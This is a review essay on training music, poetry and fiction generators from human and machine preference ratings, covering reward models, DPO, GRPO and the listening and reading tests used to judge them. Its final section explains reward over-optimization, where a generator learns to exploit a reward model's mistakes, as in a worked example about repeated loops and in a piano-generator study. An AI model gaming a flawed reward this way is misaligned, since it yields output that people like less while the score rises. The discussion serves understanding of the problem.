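Another way to save listening time is to have a machine do most of the rating. Ma and colleagues had the audio-language model Qwen3-Omni compare pairs of clips in both orders, and kept the roughly 110,000 pairs on which it gave the same answer both times. They trained their reward model, CMI-RM, first on these labels and then on 6,647 human judgements, some choices between two tracks and others scores from 1 to 5.

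| Training data | Music Arena votes predicted | CMI-Pref choices predicted | Correlation with MusicEval marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 64.3% | 71.1% | 0.51 |
| Human judgements only | 71.3% | 72.2% | 0.50 |
| Machine labels, then human judgements | 73.4% | 76.1% | 0.83 |

The combination did best on all three tests. The improvement in correlation is too large to be chance. The gains of two and four points over human judgements alone on the other two tests are less certain. CMI-Pref has only 500 test pairs, so four points there is a difference of 20 pairs.

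Training the reward model first on the machine labels barely helped until Ma and colleagues added label smoothing. Without it, accuracy on musicality rose only from 75.0% to 75.2%, because the model became overconfident. Its loss on human choices could exceed 1.2, while predicting 50% every time would give 0.69. Label smoothing sets the target probability that the labelled winner is better at 90% instead of 100%, so the ideal score gap in the Bradley–Terry model is log 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinite. With smoothing, accuracy reached 77.8%.

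Their figures also imply that one human rating was roughly as useful as 30 machine labels. A reward model trained on all 110,000 machine labels predicted 72% of CMI-Pref choices, as did one trained on about 3,500 human pairs. The comparison favours the human ratings, however, because they came from the same group of annotators as the test. Ma and colleagues suggest using at least ten times as many machine labels as human ones. Adding machine labels had diminishing returns. After further training on human pairs, a model that had started with 4,000 machine labels reached 72.6% accuracy on musicality, compared with 78.2% for one that had started with 32,000 and 76.1% for one that had started with all 110,000.

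The reward model trained only on Qwen's labels predicted people's choices better than Qwen did (71% against 60% for musicality on CMI-Pref). Dropping answers that changed with the order removed some of Qwen's mistakes, and training on so many labels probably averaged out others. Neither step can remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for polished pop, but the human ratings can correct some of it. After training on them, the reward model agreed with Qwen on musicality only 64% of the time, down from 81%.

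TuneJury used about 11,000 more human judgements than CMI-RM and no machine labels, and scored within two points of it on Music Arena. For a developer who can't pay for those extra judgements, machine labels can apparently provide much of the same benefit, as long as people supply a few thousand ratings at the end.

### An improvement from 2,301 ratings

The best evidence that a small set of ratings can improve a music generator comes from Bai and colleagues. They had 63 people rate 1,676 clips from 1 to 5, with an average of 37 ratings per person. In the first phase, people typed their own prompts and rated one clip for each. In the second, they rated four clips for the same prompt, which allowed direct comparison. The researchers also included some human-made music, which averaged 3.97, while the averages for different groups of generated clips ranged from 2.55 to 3.28. Without these better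 examples, the reward model would have had little basis for judging clips from an improved generator.

The reward model combined a pretrained CLAP network with a simple formula that predicts a clip's rating from the ratings of clips with similar embeddings. It scored several ten-second sections of each piece and averaged the results. Bai and colleagues gave every section the same peak volume so that the generator couldn't raise its score by getting louder. On clips held out of training, the model's predictions correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings. Bai and colleagues compare this with 0.61 for an image-rating model trained on about 16,000 rated images.

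Bai and colleagues then trained a diffusion model on these scores and had 21 people compare its music with the original generator's. The listeners preferred the trained model's music in 253 of 420 comparisons (60.2%). The researchers put the true win rate above 56%, with 95% confidence.

The same listeners also preferred a version trained without ratings over the original in 256 of 420 comparisons (61.0%). Its reward was a per-song form of Fréchet audio distance. A program cut each generated piece into short stretches, computed an embedding for each, and measured how far these embeddings were from those of a licensed collection of instrumental music. The two trained versions differed by three judgements out of 420, so the ratings gave no measurable advantage over a good reference collection.

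The ratings may still have helped indirectly. Bai and colleagues trained eight versions of the generator on per-song distances, using different embeddings and reference collections. According to the reward model, these versions beat the original between 49% and 78% of the time, and the one they played to listeners had tied for the highest figure. If they used those predictions to choose it, the ratings helped even though that version was not trained on them. A few thousand ratings can therefore be useful for comparing automatic rewards as well as for training.

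Listeners heard only five seconds of each piece, which is long enough to notice clearer sound or more realistic instruments but not to follow how a tune develops. The result shows that about 2,300 ratings can be enough to audibly improve short stretches of recorded music, though improving composition may take more.

### About 2,000 expert pairs

Feng and colleagues used even fewer preference pairs for StepFun's song generator, but they had experts rank songs in groups of four and kept only the highest- and lowest-ranked songs from each group. The table compares the generator before and after DPO.

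| Automatic measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SongBench, musicality (1–10) | 5.64 | 5.75 |
| SongBench, average of seven qualities (1–10) | 6.54 | 6.64 |
| AudioBox, enjoyment (1–10) | 7.63 | 7.71 |
| AudioBox, production quality (1–10) | 8.27 | 8.39 |
| Match with the description (similarity) | 0.416 | 0.447 |

All five measures improved, which makes it less likely that DPO raised one at the expense of the others. But the gains on the ten-point scales are only about 0.1, and Feng and colleagues report no listening test of the two versions.

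A difference of 0.1 may not reflect anything listeners care about. On SongBench's musicality measure, Suno v5 scored 5.70 and Suno v5.5 scored 5.59, a gap about as large as the gain from DPO. Yet v5.5 ranked above v5 on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, which is based on blind votes. The leaderboard used different prompts, so the two rankings needn't agree, but a 0.11 rise in musicality is not good evidence that people would prefer the result. StepFun's finished system placed fourth on the leaderboard, but this doesn't show what DPO contributed, because the version without DPO wasn't entered.

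### Which pairs to rate

Both projects had people rate several outputs for the same prompt. This matters because a reward model can look accurate just by learning which prompts tend to produce good music. Bai and colleagues found that several versions of their reward model had similar overall correlations with people's ratings, but differed more in how well they ranked clips for the same prompt. Training relies on this ranking ability because it works by comparing alternatives. Pairing clips by prompt also helped when they trained the generator, although they measured this with the reward model rather than listeners.

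Ratings are more reliable when the gap in quality is wide. Suppose the quality of a generator's songs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Two random songs will differ by 1.1 on average, and the best and worst of four by 2.1. A listener would pick the better song about 75% of the time with the smaller gap and 89% with the larger one. StepFun's experts had to listen to four songs for each pair, but those pairs were probably much less noisy than random ones.

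However, a reward model trained only on pairs with wide gaps in ratings learns only obvious differences. Kim and colleagues paired SongEval songs whose average marks were at least half a point apart. TuneJury predicted 91% of these pairs correctly, compared with 67% of AIME pairs and 72% of MusicPrefs pairs. Yet leaving the SongEval pairs out of training improved TuneJury's correlation with people's marks from 0.61 to 0.63 on PAM and from 0.67 to 0.72 on MusicEval. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the wide gaps, though SongEval also differs from their other collections in having full-length songs and no prompts.

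A developer could instead use the reward model to choose which pairs people hear next, a method called active learning. When TuneJury's scores for two clips were far apart, it was right 97% of the time. If a model can predict a listener's choice with 97% confidence, asking for it yields only about 0.2 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when the model gives each clip a 50% chance. TuneJury did no better than chance when its scores were almost equal, so those pairs look like the best ones to ask about.

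However, a reward model may score two clips about equally for two reasons. It may not have learned the relevant difference yet, which makes a rating valuable, or the clips may be equally good, in which case the listener's answer is nearly random. One way to separate these cases is to train several reward models on the same ratings and ask people about pairs for which the models' predictions differ. Christiano and colleagues did this with clips of robots and games, but in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. None of the music projects in this section selected pairs this way, so its value for music is unknown.

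### Ratings go out of date

A set of ratings that is large enough for today's generators may not be enough for next year's. In February and March 2026, people on Music Arena compared music from several systems that were too new to appear in TuneJury's training data. TuneJury correctly predicted only 54% of those votes, down from 72% on earlier ones, and CMI-RM predicted 56%. TuneJury was systematically wrong about particular systems. For example, when voters rejected a track by the new version of ACE-Step, TuneJury predicted the wrong winner 74% of the time.

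Kim and colleagues found a cheap partial remedy, which they call anchor calibration. They left TuneJury's scores r unchanged but estimated a correction β for each generator:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − β_A) − (r(B) − β_B))

Here β_A and β_B are the corrections for the generators that made clips A and B, and σ is the same function as in DPO. Suppose TuneJury scores every clip from a new generator one point too high. When one of these clips is compared with an equally good clip from a familiar generator, TuneJury gives it a 73% chance of winning, but listeners choose it only half the time. A few such comparisons reveal the error, and setting the new generator's β to 1 removes it. One familiar generator keeps a β of zero so that the scores keep their original meaning.

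With about 100 new pairs, the corrections raised accuracy on the February and March votes by about five points. Rating that many pairs would take half an hour at Branwen's pace. Corrections based on 10 pairs helped as much as retraining TuneJury with 250. But the corrections soon went out of date. TuneJury predicted 64% of April's votes without correction, and corrections based on 30 pairs from February and March lowered this to 61%. New corrections based on April's votes didn't help either.

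This kind of calibration helps rank different companies' systems, but it can't help train a single generator, because if A and B come from the same generator, they have the same β, which cancels out of the formula. Best-of-n, DPO and policy gradients all compare outputs of one generator with each other, so a developer whose reward model has gone out of date needs new ratings of that generator's outputs.

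### Why 7,400 ratings could fail where 2,301 worked

Branwen kept his ratings up to date by rating new tunes in each of his 23 rounds. He also collected more than three times as many ratings as Bai and colleagues, but his trained generator won only 44% of blind comparisons. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect.

| | Branwen | Bai and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
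| Output | Folk tunes in notation | 32-second instrumental recordings | Recordings of full songs |
| Same prompt for the outputs compared | Only "X:" | For many clips | Always |
| Form of the ratings | Choices between two | Marks from 1 to 5 | Widest pair from each ranking of four |
| Basis of the reward model | GPT-2, trained on English and then on tunes | CLAP, trained on sound and text | No reward model |
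| Training method | PPO | KTO, with new clips for every update | DPO on fixed pairs |
| Evidence of improvement | None in a blind test | 60% win rate in a blind test | Small gains on automatic measures |

The most important difference may be that Bai and colleagues generated recordings, which can improve in sound quality. Listeners notice sound quality within seconds, and pretrained audio networks already represent it. Branwen heard every tune through the same synthesizer, so only the notes could get better. The success of Bai and colleagues therefore doesn't show that 2,301 ratings would have been enough to improve his melodies.

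The effect of pretrained features is hard to separate from this. CLAP had learned to connect sounds with descriptions, while GPT-2 had learned to predict the next character or word, first in English and then in ABC. Someone could test the two explanations with Branwen's existing ratings by playing the tunes through a synthesizer, computing audio embeddings and training a small reward model on them. If it predicted his choices much better than the GPT-2 reward model did, GPT-2's features were the problem. If it did equally badly, the pairs may have contained too little information, or a synthesized folk tune may lack most of the qualities that audio networks recognize.

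The training method is another complication. PPO repeatedly made Branwen's generator collapse, and the final test can't show whether the ratings, the reward model or PPO was responsible. According to *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, OpenAI's code also contained a rule, intended for English prose, that gave any output without an early full stop a fixed score of −1. Most ABC tunes contain no full stops, so nearly every tune got the same score, and training on them was impossible until Branwen found and removed the rule.

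Branwen also used machine labels, but they helped less. His 18,100 automatic pairs mostly identified formal faults, and he trained on them together with his own ratings. Ma and colleagues used machine labels about musicality and trained on the human judgements last, so that people had the final say. They had only about 6,600 human judgements, fewer than Branwen, but they tested CMI-RM by using it to choose among finished clips, which is much easier than training a generator on its scores.

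## Does the method work for poetry and fiction?

Preference training can improve short fiction, according to one project that tested its stories on human judges. There is very little evidence either way for poetry, because hardly anyone has trained a generator on readers' ratings of poems.

Comparing stories takes longer than comparing short tunes. Branwen compared two tunes in 18 seconds. The stories in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) average 550 words, so reading a pair at 240 words a minute takes more than four and a half minutes. At that rate, 7,400 comparisons would take about 565 hours, compared with 37 hours at Branwen's pace. Poems are shorter, but many need a second reading. A last line can also change the meaning of everything before it, so a reader can't safely stop after a weak start.

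Judging text also takes knowledge of the world. If a poem compares a widow's kitchen to a stopped clock, a reader has to know something about grief and kitchens to tell whether the comparison works. A reward model needs the same knowledge to tell a good comparison from a random one, and it has to get that knowledge from pretraining.

Form is much easier to check. *LyriCAR* (2025), on translating song lyrics, trains a model with GRPO on several automatic rewards, one of which is for line length:

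reward = 1 − (|L₁ − L| + … + |L_N − L|) / (N × L)

Here L is the target length, and L₁ to L_N are the lengths of the N lines. If the target is 10 syllables and four lines have 10, 9, 10 and 12, the reward is 1 − 3/40, or 0.925. Four lines of nonsense with the same lengths would get the same reward. Even a reward for form can be too narrow. The rhyme reward in *LyriCAR* compares each line with the next, so a Shakespearean sonnet, which mostly rhymes alternate lines, would score badly. Yi and colleagues tried to reward meaning automatically, but their experts still saw the widest gap between the generator and human poets in meaning.

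### Chat models have already learned from preferences

The chat models people use to write poems have already been trained on human preferences, though not mainly on preferences about poetry. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish to introduce the problem of defining a preference.

This general training can include poems that no reader has rated. In an example from *MatrixReward* (2026), a user asks for a poem about a girl who doesn't give him butterflies, because butterflies leave and his feelings won't. The model wrote eight poems, and a program compared them in pairs on four criteria written for this request. One poem received a total reward of 1.95, which was 1.4 standard deviations above the group's average of 1.50, so training would make the model more likely to write it. One of the criteria required an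 original poem rather than prose, advice or moralizing, which a dull poem can meet as easily as a good one.

General preference training may even make verse worse in some respects. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In a small contest, human judges found the untuned models' poems the most original in every case, while the chat versions' poems were more pleasant but less original. The chat versions had received ordinary fine-tuning as well as preference training, so we can't tell from the contest which was responsible. But the results suggest that ratings collected for helpfulness are a poor substitute for ratings of poems.

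### Shakespeare against the machine

The most direct experiment on verse involved no human readers. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 131 Shakespeare sonnets, then applied DPO using pairs that ranked Shakespeare's lines above the model's own. It built the pairs in three ways and measured the results with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short character sequences a continuation shares with Shakespeare's actual lines. The fine-tuned model scored about 42.

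| Source of the pairs | Number of pairs | Change in chrF after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The sonnets used for fine-tuning | 97 | +0.19 |
| Sonnets left out of fine-tuning | 65 | +0.28 |
| The same left-out sonnets, with up to five rejected versions of each | 325 | 0 |

These gains are tiny. Changing only the random seed made the fine-tuned model's score vary with a standard deviation of 0.28. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 added 0.57, about twice the gain from the best DPO run. The scores came from only 12 sonnets, which the researchers also used to decide when to stop training, and this tends to inflate the result. Training on the 325 pairs gave the worst score, probably because they contained only 65 different openings. Extra rejected versions of the same poem apparently helped the generator little.

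A larger gain in chrF wouldn't have meant better poems anyway, because chrF measures how many character sequences a continuation shares with Shakespeare's. An excellent continuation with few sequences in common with his would score about as badly as a poor one.

The pairs have a similar fault, which the mathematics of DPO makes clear. Let d(x) be the probability that Shakespeare would write the continuation x, and p(x) the probability that the generator would. If every winner comes from Shakespeare and every loser from the generator, the scores that best predict the winners are

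r(x) = log [d(x) / p(x)]

A continuation therefore scores highly if it is more typical of Shakespeare than of the generator, whether or not it is good. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal generator, with β = 1, gives

p*(x) = p(x) × d(x) / p(x) = d(x)

With a β of 1, the generator would aim to imitate Shakespeare exactly, as it would under maximum likelihood. The study used a β of 0.2, which raises the ratio of Shakespeare's probability to the generator's, d(x)/p(x), to the fifth power. A continuation twice as likely to come from Shakespeare as from the generator is then boosted 32 times instead of 2, so training exaggerates whatever is most typical of him.

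With fewer than a hundred poems, a generator is likely to pick up the easiest differences, such as the use of "doth" and "thee". It may also copy. The paper describes the vocabulary as suitably elevated in a continuation of Sonnet 132 by the fine-tuned model, before DPO. But the continuation's first three lines, starting with "Those lips that Love's own hand did make", are almost word for word from Sonnet 145. After the copied lines, the model writes the garbled line "Who liped in assent to kiss each other's burs".

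To teach good writing, the pairs would have to differ in quality rather than authorship. For example, a reader could compare two continuations by the same generator, so that archaic words appeared about equally often among winners and losers. For a set this small, that would take a few hours of reading.

### Seven months of criticism

A poet can also criticize a draft in words, which conveys far more than a choice between two poems. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, ran a seven-month workshop in Hebrew with GPT-4. In each session they introduced a principle of poetry, asked for drafts, criticized them and asked for revisions. The model then summarized the principle, and they gave it the summary in later sessions. The model's weights never changed, so whatever it learned in the workshop was stored only as text in the conversation.

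Tohar and colleagues then showed poems to 50 humanities students and graduates. Each person read three of the model's poems and three by established poets, without knowing the proportions, and labelled each as human or machine-made. They labelled the poets' work as human 54% of the time and the model's 52% of the time. The 95% interval for this two-point difference runs from −14 to +18 points, so the readers may have had a modest ability to tell the poems apart or none.

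Readers judged who had written the poems, not which poems were better. They also didn't see any poems that GPT-4 had written without the workshop, so the test can't show that seven months of criticism improved the model's poetry. A commercial publisher did release a collection of the model's poems, after its editor removed a few and reordered the rest.

The workshop failed to teach GPT-4 consistent rhyme and metre. Tohar and colleagues blame the way the model predicts one word at a time, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its failure is weak evidence about later models. A program could also have checked the rhymes after every draft.

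### Readers' ratings as a test

Recent projects in Arabic and Chinese verse use people's ratings of poems only to evaluate finished systems. *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* (2026) fine-tuned language models on poetry, and two annotators gave the best model 3.99 out of 5. *Jiuge-Tuiqiao* (2026) used volunteers' ratings to evaluate a system that helps people revise classical Chinese poems. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) reviews the generation of classical Chinese poetry and describes progress on metre, emotion and style, but no training on readers' ratings. No project from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a verse generator on readers' ratings and then shown that readers liked its poems better.

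Readers probably agree enough about poems for their ratings to be good material for a reward model. In *Shaer* (2026), which describes another Arabic generator, three annotators scored poems from 1 to 5. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for coherence and 0.76 for poetic quality. The cost of having people read poems and the lack of a large public collection of rated poems are more likely obstacles than disagreement between readers.

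*Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) offers the best recent comparison of a strong model's poetry with human poetry. Five native Korean speakers studying Korean literature ranked the three poems in each of 40 sets by how naturally they read as human poetry. Each set had one human poem, one that GPT-5.2 wrote from a plain request, and one that it wrote with guidance on measurable features of form. A first place earned two points and a second place one, so the maximum score was 80.

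| Source of the poem | Average points per evaluator |
|---|---|
| Human poet | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with guidance | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with a plain request | 26.2 |

Five evaluators ranked the poems for naturalness, and they placed the plain version clearly below the guided version and the human poems. The guided version and the human poems did not differ significantly, though so few evaluators could easily miss a modest gap. Their agreement was only 0.38, perhaps because the better poems were hard to tell apart. The rankings also don't establish quality, since a mediocre poem can sound natural. Still, the guidance made a large difference without any preference training, so tests of preference training on verse should compare it with a well-written prompt as well as a plain one.

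### What a judge can learn from votes

Fiction has far more data, because readers on the web vote on stories. Fein and colleagues took their data from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. They paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as preferred.

Raw votes are misleading, however. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the more popular story had appeared later. They also required at least 10 votes for each story and a difference of at least 25%. In 65% of the remaining pairs, the longer story had more votes, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

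Cleaning the data mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about timing reached 65% accuracy. Trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but no correction for length, it reached 70% and mostly chose the longer story. It did better when trained on the 43,827 clean pairs. The best reward model, with 8 billion weights, matched 78% of the votes, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general chat model that Fein and colleagues tried.

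But a reward model that was 78% accurate on human-written stories helped only a little with machine-written ones. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the model to pick the best and worst. Crowdworkers preferred the top-rated story 57% of the time and the bottom-rated one 41% of the time, which is a win rate of 58%. Comparing the top of 64 stories with the bottom overstates the benefit. If an average story lies midway between them on the Bradley–Terry scale, the top-rated story would beat it only about 54% of the time.

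*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives judges a different task, picking the best of four stories. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, while several dedicated reward models did worse than guessing. Existing judges make mistakes partly because they tend to prefer machine-written stories. They did much worse on the part of the test where a person wrote the best story and machines wrote the other three. A generator trained on such a judge would learn to write more like a machine.

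Xia and colleagues trained their own judge on about 100,000 pairs, and it scored 75.0% on the test. Readers' behaviour determined the winner in only about 6,000 pairs. In another 30,000, a language model damaged a human story, for instance by rewriting the ending, and the original counted as better. In 10,000 more, the winning continuation came from a model that was shown how the human author continued the story. A language model chose the winners in most of the rest. Four language models also did the first round of judging for the test, before people checked the results, so a judge whose preferences resemble those models' has an advantage.

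Xia and colleagues then tested the new judge with best-of-n. For each of about 100 story ideas, Llama 3.1 wrote 16 stories, human annotators ranked them all, and each judge picked one. When the new judge and an older one disagreed, the annotators usually ranked the new judge's pick higher, and they ranked it lower in fewer than 30% of cases. This shows that the new judge is better than the old ones, but the test did not measure how much readers would gain over a story picked at random. Xia and colleagues also did not train a generator with the new judge.

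### Stories that people preferred

The storytelling project with the strongest result, *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), did train a generator. It started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, each judged by professional screenwriters, which is fewer choices than Branwen made alone.

Their judge is a language model that analyzes both stories in writing before choosing one. They first trained it on about 1,400 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations of its own choices, all from cases where Gemini agreed with the screenwriters regardless of which story came first. They then trained the judge with GRPO on the remaining human-labeled pairs and on pairs where several strong models agreed, rewarding correct choices.

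The judge agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 new pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model the same size as the judge agreed on only 54.1%, which is not significantly better than guessing. This is relevant to Branwen's failure, because he used an ordinary reward model with a similar number of human ratings and a far smaller network. Ordinary reward models can work well with more data, as one did for Fein and colleagues, who had ten times as many pairs and had removed the close contests.

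Li and colleagues used their judge to train a generator with 72 billion weights, already trained on a large collection of fiction. For each prompt, the generator wrote several continuations. The program picked one at random as a reference, and each of the others scored +1 if the judge ranked it above the reference and −1 if not. Human annotators then compared stories for 300 new prompts.

| The trained generator against | Won | Tied | Lost | Win rate without ties |
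|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same generator before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% | 81% |
| A version trained on the Bradley–Terry reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% | 70% |

The first row shows a large effect, comparable to MusicRL's. The human ratings don't explain all of it, because an unreported number of the judge's training pairs came from other models. If the annotators were screenwriters too, the improvement is by screenwriters' standards, and the public might notice less of it. Li and colleagues point out that they haven't tried the method on poetry. Poems rarely come with an outline, but the generator they tested received character profiles and an outline of what should happen next, which gave the judge something definite to check.

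A more accurate judge does not always produce a better generator. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story generators with DPO on new pairs, using judges of many sizes. Some judges reasoned before answering and others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the generator trained by the judge that answered at once did better at its peak.

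In that study, "better" means a higher rating from an even larger judge, which was trained on the *LitBench* votes and matched 79% of them. No readers compared the stories, and a check with a different automatic judge was inconclusive. The quick judges also resembled the large judge in answering immediately, and they were trained by a different method from the reasoning judges. Even so, a developer on a small project with two candidate judges should train a generator briefly on each and read the results, instead of just choosing the more accurate judge.

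Training also helps explain why reasoning helped Li and colleagues' judge but lowered accuracy in *LitBench* from 78% to 72%. *LitBench* only trained its judge to imitate another model's explanations, while Li and colleagues also rewarded theirs for correct verdicts. When Raychev and colleagues tried imitation alone, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.7%, but rewarding correct verdicts raised it to 83.2%.

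### Experts and other readers

All these judges learn somebody's taste, and popular taste may favour easy writing. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. Those are merits, but forum users who quickly reward them may overlook a quiet story. Fein and colleagues also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated.

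The best-known result on verse comes from GPT-3.5, an old model. In an experiment described in Revista Bula's *ChatGPT escreve poesia melhor que Shakespeare, Dickinson e Plath*, Porter and Machery had 696 people rate poems by famous poets and GPT-3.5's imitations. The imitations scored higher on 13 of 14 qualities, including beauty and rhythm, but had no significant advantage in originality. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the imitations because they were direct and easy to understand. Ratings fell when people were told that a machine had written a poem, so anyone collecting ratings should hide the author. More recently, 24 Канал's *Не такая уж ерунда* (2026) reported on a blind test in which readers rated AI fiction above human work, and attributed the result to the AI fiction's simplicity and clear structure.

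A poem by Emily Dickinson shows what such readers may be missing. In *How AI poetry betrays our desire for human connection*, Bishop, Santilli and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first stanza of her poem about a meadow-bee and asked it to finish the poem in her style. Its versions consistently told a fluent, logical story about freedom in nature. Dickinson's poem goes from flirting with buttercups to running away from the police and jumping peninsulas to escape someone. A reader comparing the two quickly could easily find hers more confusing.

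The clearest comparison of experts with other readers concerns prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 people trained in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compare passages of up to 450 words. Human writers and AI models had written the passages in imitation of well-known authors. Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro* gives the estimated chance that each group would prefer ChatGPT's passage.

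| | Prompted with instructions and examples | Fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, trained writers | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| Quality, other readers | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| Style, trained writers | 32.0% | 74.1% |
| Style, other readers | 52.5% | 80.3% |

With prompting alone, the two groups had opposite preferences. A generator trained on the general readers' choices would have learned to write more of the over-explained emotions and worn-out metaphors that, according to Dhillon, the experts disliked.

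The experts, who were trained writers, also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement about quality was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. If both answers are equally common, two experts would agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on about 54%. If each group also has a shared favourite in every pair and its members depart from it at random, an expert picks the group's favourite 82% of the time and a general reader 64% of the time. One expert choice then gives as much information as five or six choices by general readers. This is a strong argument for using experts when a project can collect only a few thousand ratings, provided the developer wants writing that experts like. General readers may also have real differences in taste, which this calculation treats as noise.

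Fine-tuning on books, without using anyone's ratings, raised the experts' estimated preference for the AI passages by 38 points, compared with 8 for the other readers. This brought the two groups' overall preferences into agreement. A developer who wants better literary prose may therefore gain more from fine-tuning on excellent books than from collecting preferences, if enough suitable books exist and the developer has the right to use them.

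Matching an author's style, however, is different from writing well. For imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro, both groups together chose the AI passage 94% of the time for style but only 49% for quality. There were just 72 comparisons, nine of them by trained writers, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. A poetry generator that learned to prefer Shakespeare's lines to its own could likewise improve more in style than in quality.

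## What goes wrong when the learned score is pushed too far?

A reward model scores outputs most reliably when they resemble the ones people rated, but training moves the generator away from such outputs. If the reward model overrates some of the unfamiliar outputs, the generator will learn to produce more of them. People may then like the outputs less even as the learned score rises, a problem called over-optimization.

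To see how this happens, suppose the reference model in the earlier three-tune example also composes a fourth piece, a loop, one time in a thousand. Listeners would find it as dull as the dull tune, so its true quality is 0. But nobody has rated a loop, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a 5. The table shows what a perfectly trained generator would produce as the developer weakens the KL penalty by lowering β.

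| | KL to the reference model | Share of loops | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| β = 2 | 0.08 | 0.9% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| β = 1 | 0.49 | 6.4% | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.5 | 4.7 | 73% | 4.07 | 0.43 |

At first, loops are so rare that the mistake hardly matters, and true quality doubles. Then loops dominate the output, and the generator ends up worse than before training. Tracking the learned score would not reveal this decline, because the score rises fastest in the last row.

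Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that a language model's true quality rose and then fell as it moved away from the reference model. MusicRL's developers avoided the fall by listening to the results and stopping training early.

### A piano generator trained for enjoyment

A more recent experiment shows both the benefit of a short training run and the danger of a long one. Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025), in *SMART*, trained a small generator of piano MIDI on the enjoyment score from AudioBox, which predicts how people would rate a ten-second clip out of 10. AudioBox scores only audio, so a program first played each piece through a sampled Yamaha piano.

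Training used GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.04). At each step, the generator composed eight pieces for each of eight prompts, and each prompt specified only a random tempo and time signature. The 200 steps produced 12,800 pieces and took 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Fourteen researchers from a computer science department then rated short excerpts from the original and trained generators, in random order and without labels. Across 399 ratings, the original averaged about 4.1 out of 10 and the trained version about 5.3, a gain of 1.22 points (95% interval 0.61 to 1.83).

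The trained generator wrote fewer pauses, used a wider range of pitches and varied the loudness more. Some of the original generator's pieces had very few notes or no changes in loudness, so much of the gain may have come from fixing these obvious faults.

Listeners heard both generators through the same sampled piano, so the improvement must have come from the notes and their loudness, not from better recording quality. An audio network trained on other people's ratings can evidently help a generator of symbolic music without the developer collecting new ratings for training. This makes it more plausible that GPT-2's features, rather than the synthesized sound, held back Branwen's reward model.

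Jonason and colleagues also trained the generator for 1,000 steps, once with the KL penalty and once without it. The enjoyment score rose further, but the pieces became less varied. To check for variety, they averaged the piano rolls (grids showing which pitches sound at each moment) of 1,000 pieces. Averaging many different pieces gives a blur, but after the longer runs distinct patterns appeared, which means that many pieces had the same notes at the same time. Nobody rated these pieces, so the experiment can't show whether people enjoyed each piece less.

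### Scores higher than great pianists'

Even after 200 steps, the trained generator's pieces often scored higher than recordings by great pianists. AudioBox gave an enjoyment score of 7.60 to Vladimir Ashkenazy playing a Chopin waltz, 7.12 to Keith Jarrett and 6.95 to Ingrid Haebler playing Mozart. Silence got 3.24 and white noise 2.37. The score therefore separates music from noise, but it is a poor guide to which of two good performances is better.

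Part of the problem is that AudioBox processes only ten seconds of audio, so it can't reward a theme that returns a minute later. Its scores also depend heavily on the sound of the instrument. When Jonason and colleagues played the same ten pieces through five sets of instrument samples, the average enjoyment score ranged from 5.35 to 6.60. A fine performance on an old recording could therefore score lower because of its sound.

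The comparison is also unfair to the pianists, because the generator was trained to score highly on AudioBox, while the pianists were playing for people.

### Why a perfect score still narrows the output

A generator can lose variety even when the reward model makes no mistakes. Without a KL penalty, it maximizes its average reward by producing the single best piece every time, since any other piece would lower the average. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single output to the goal of maximizing average reward. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it, so the developer has to set the penalty carefully.

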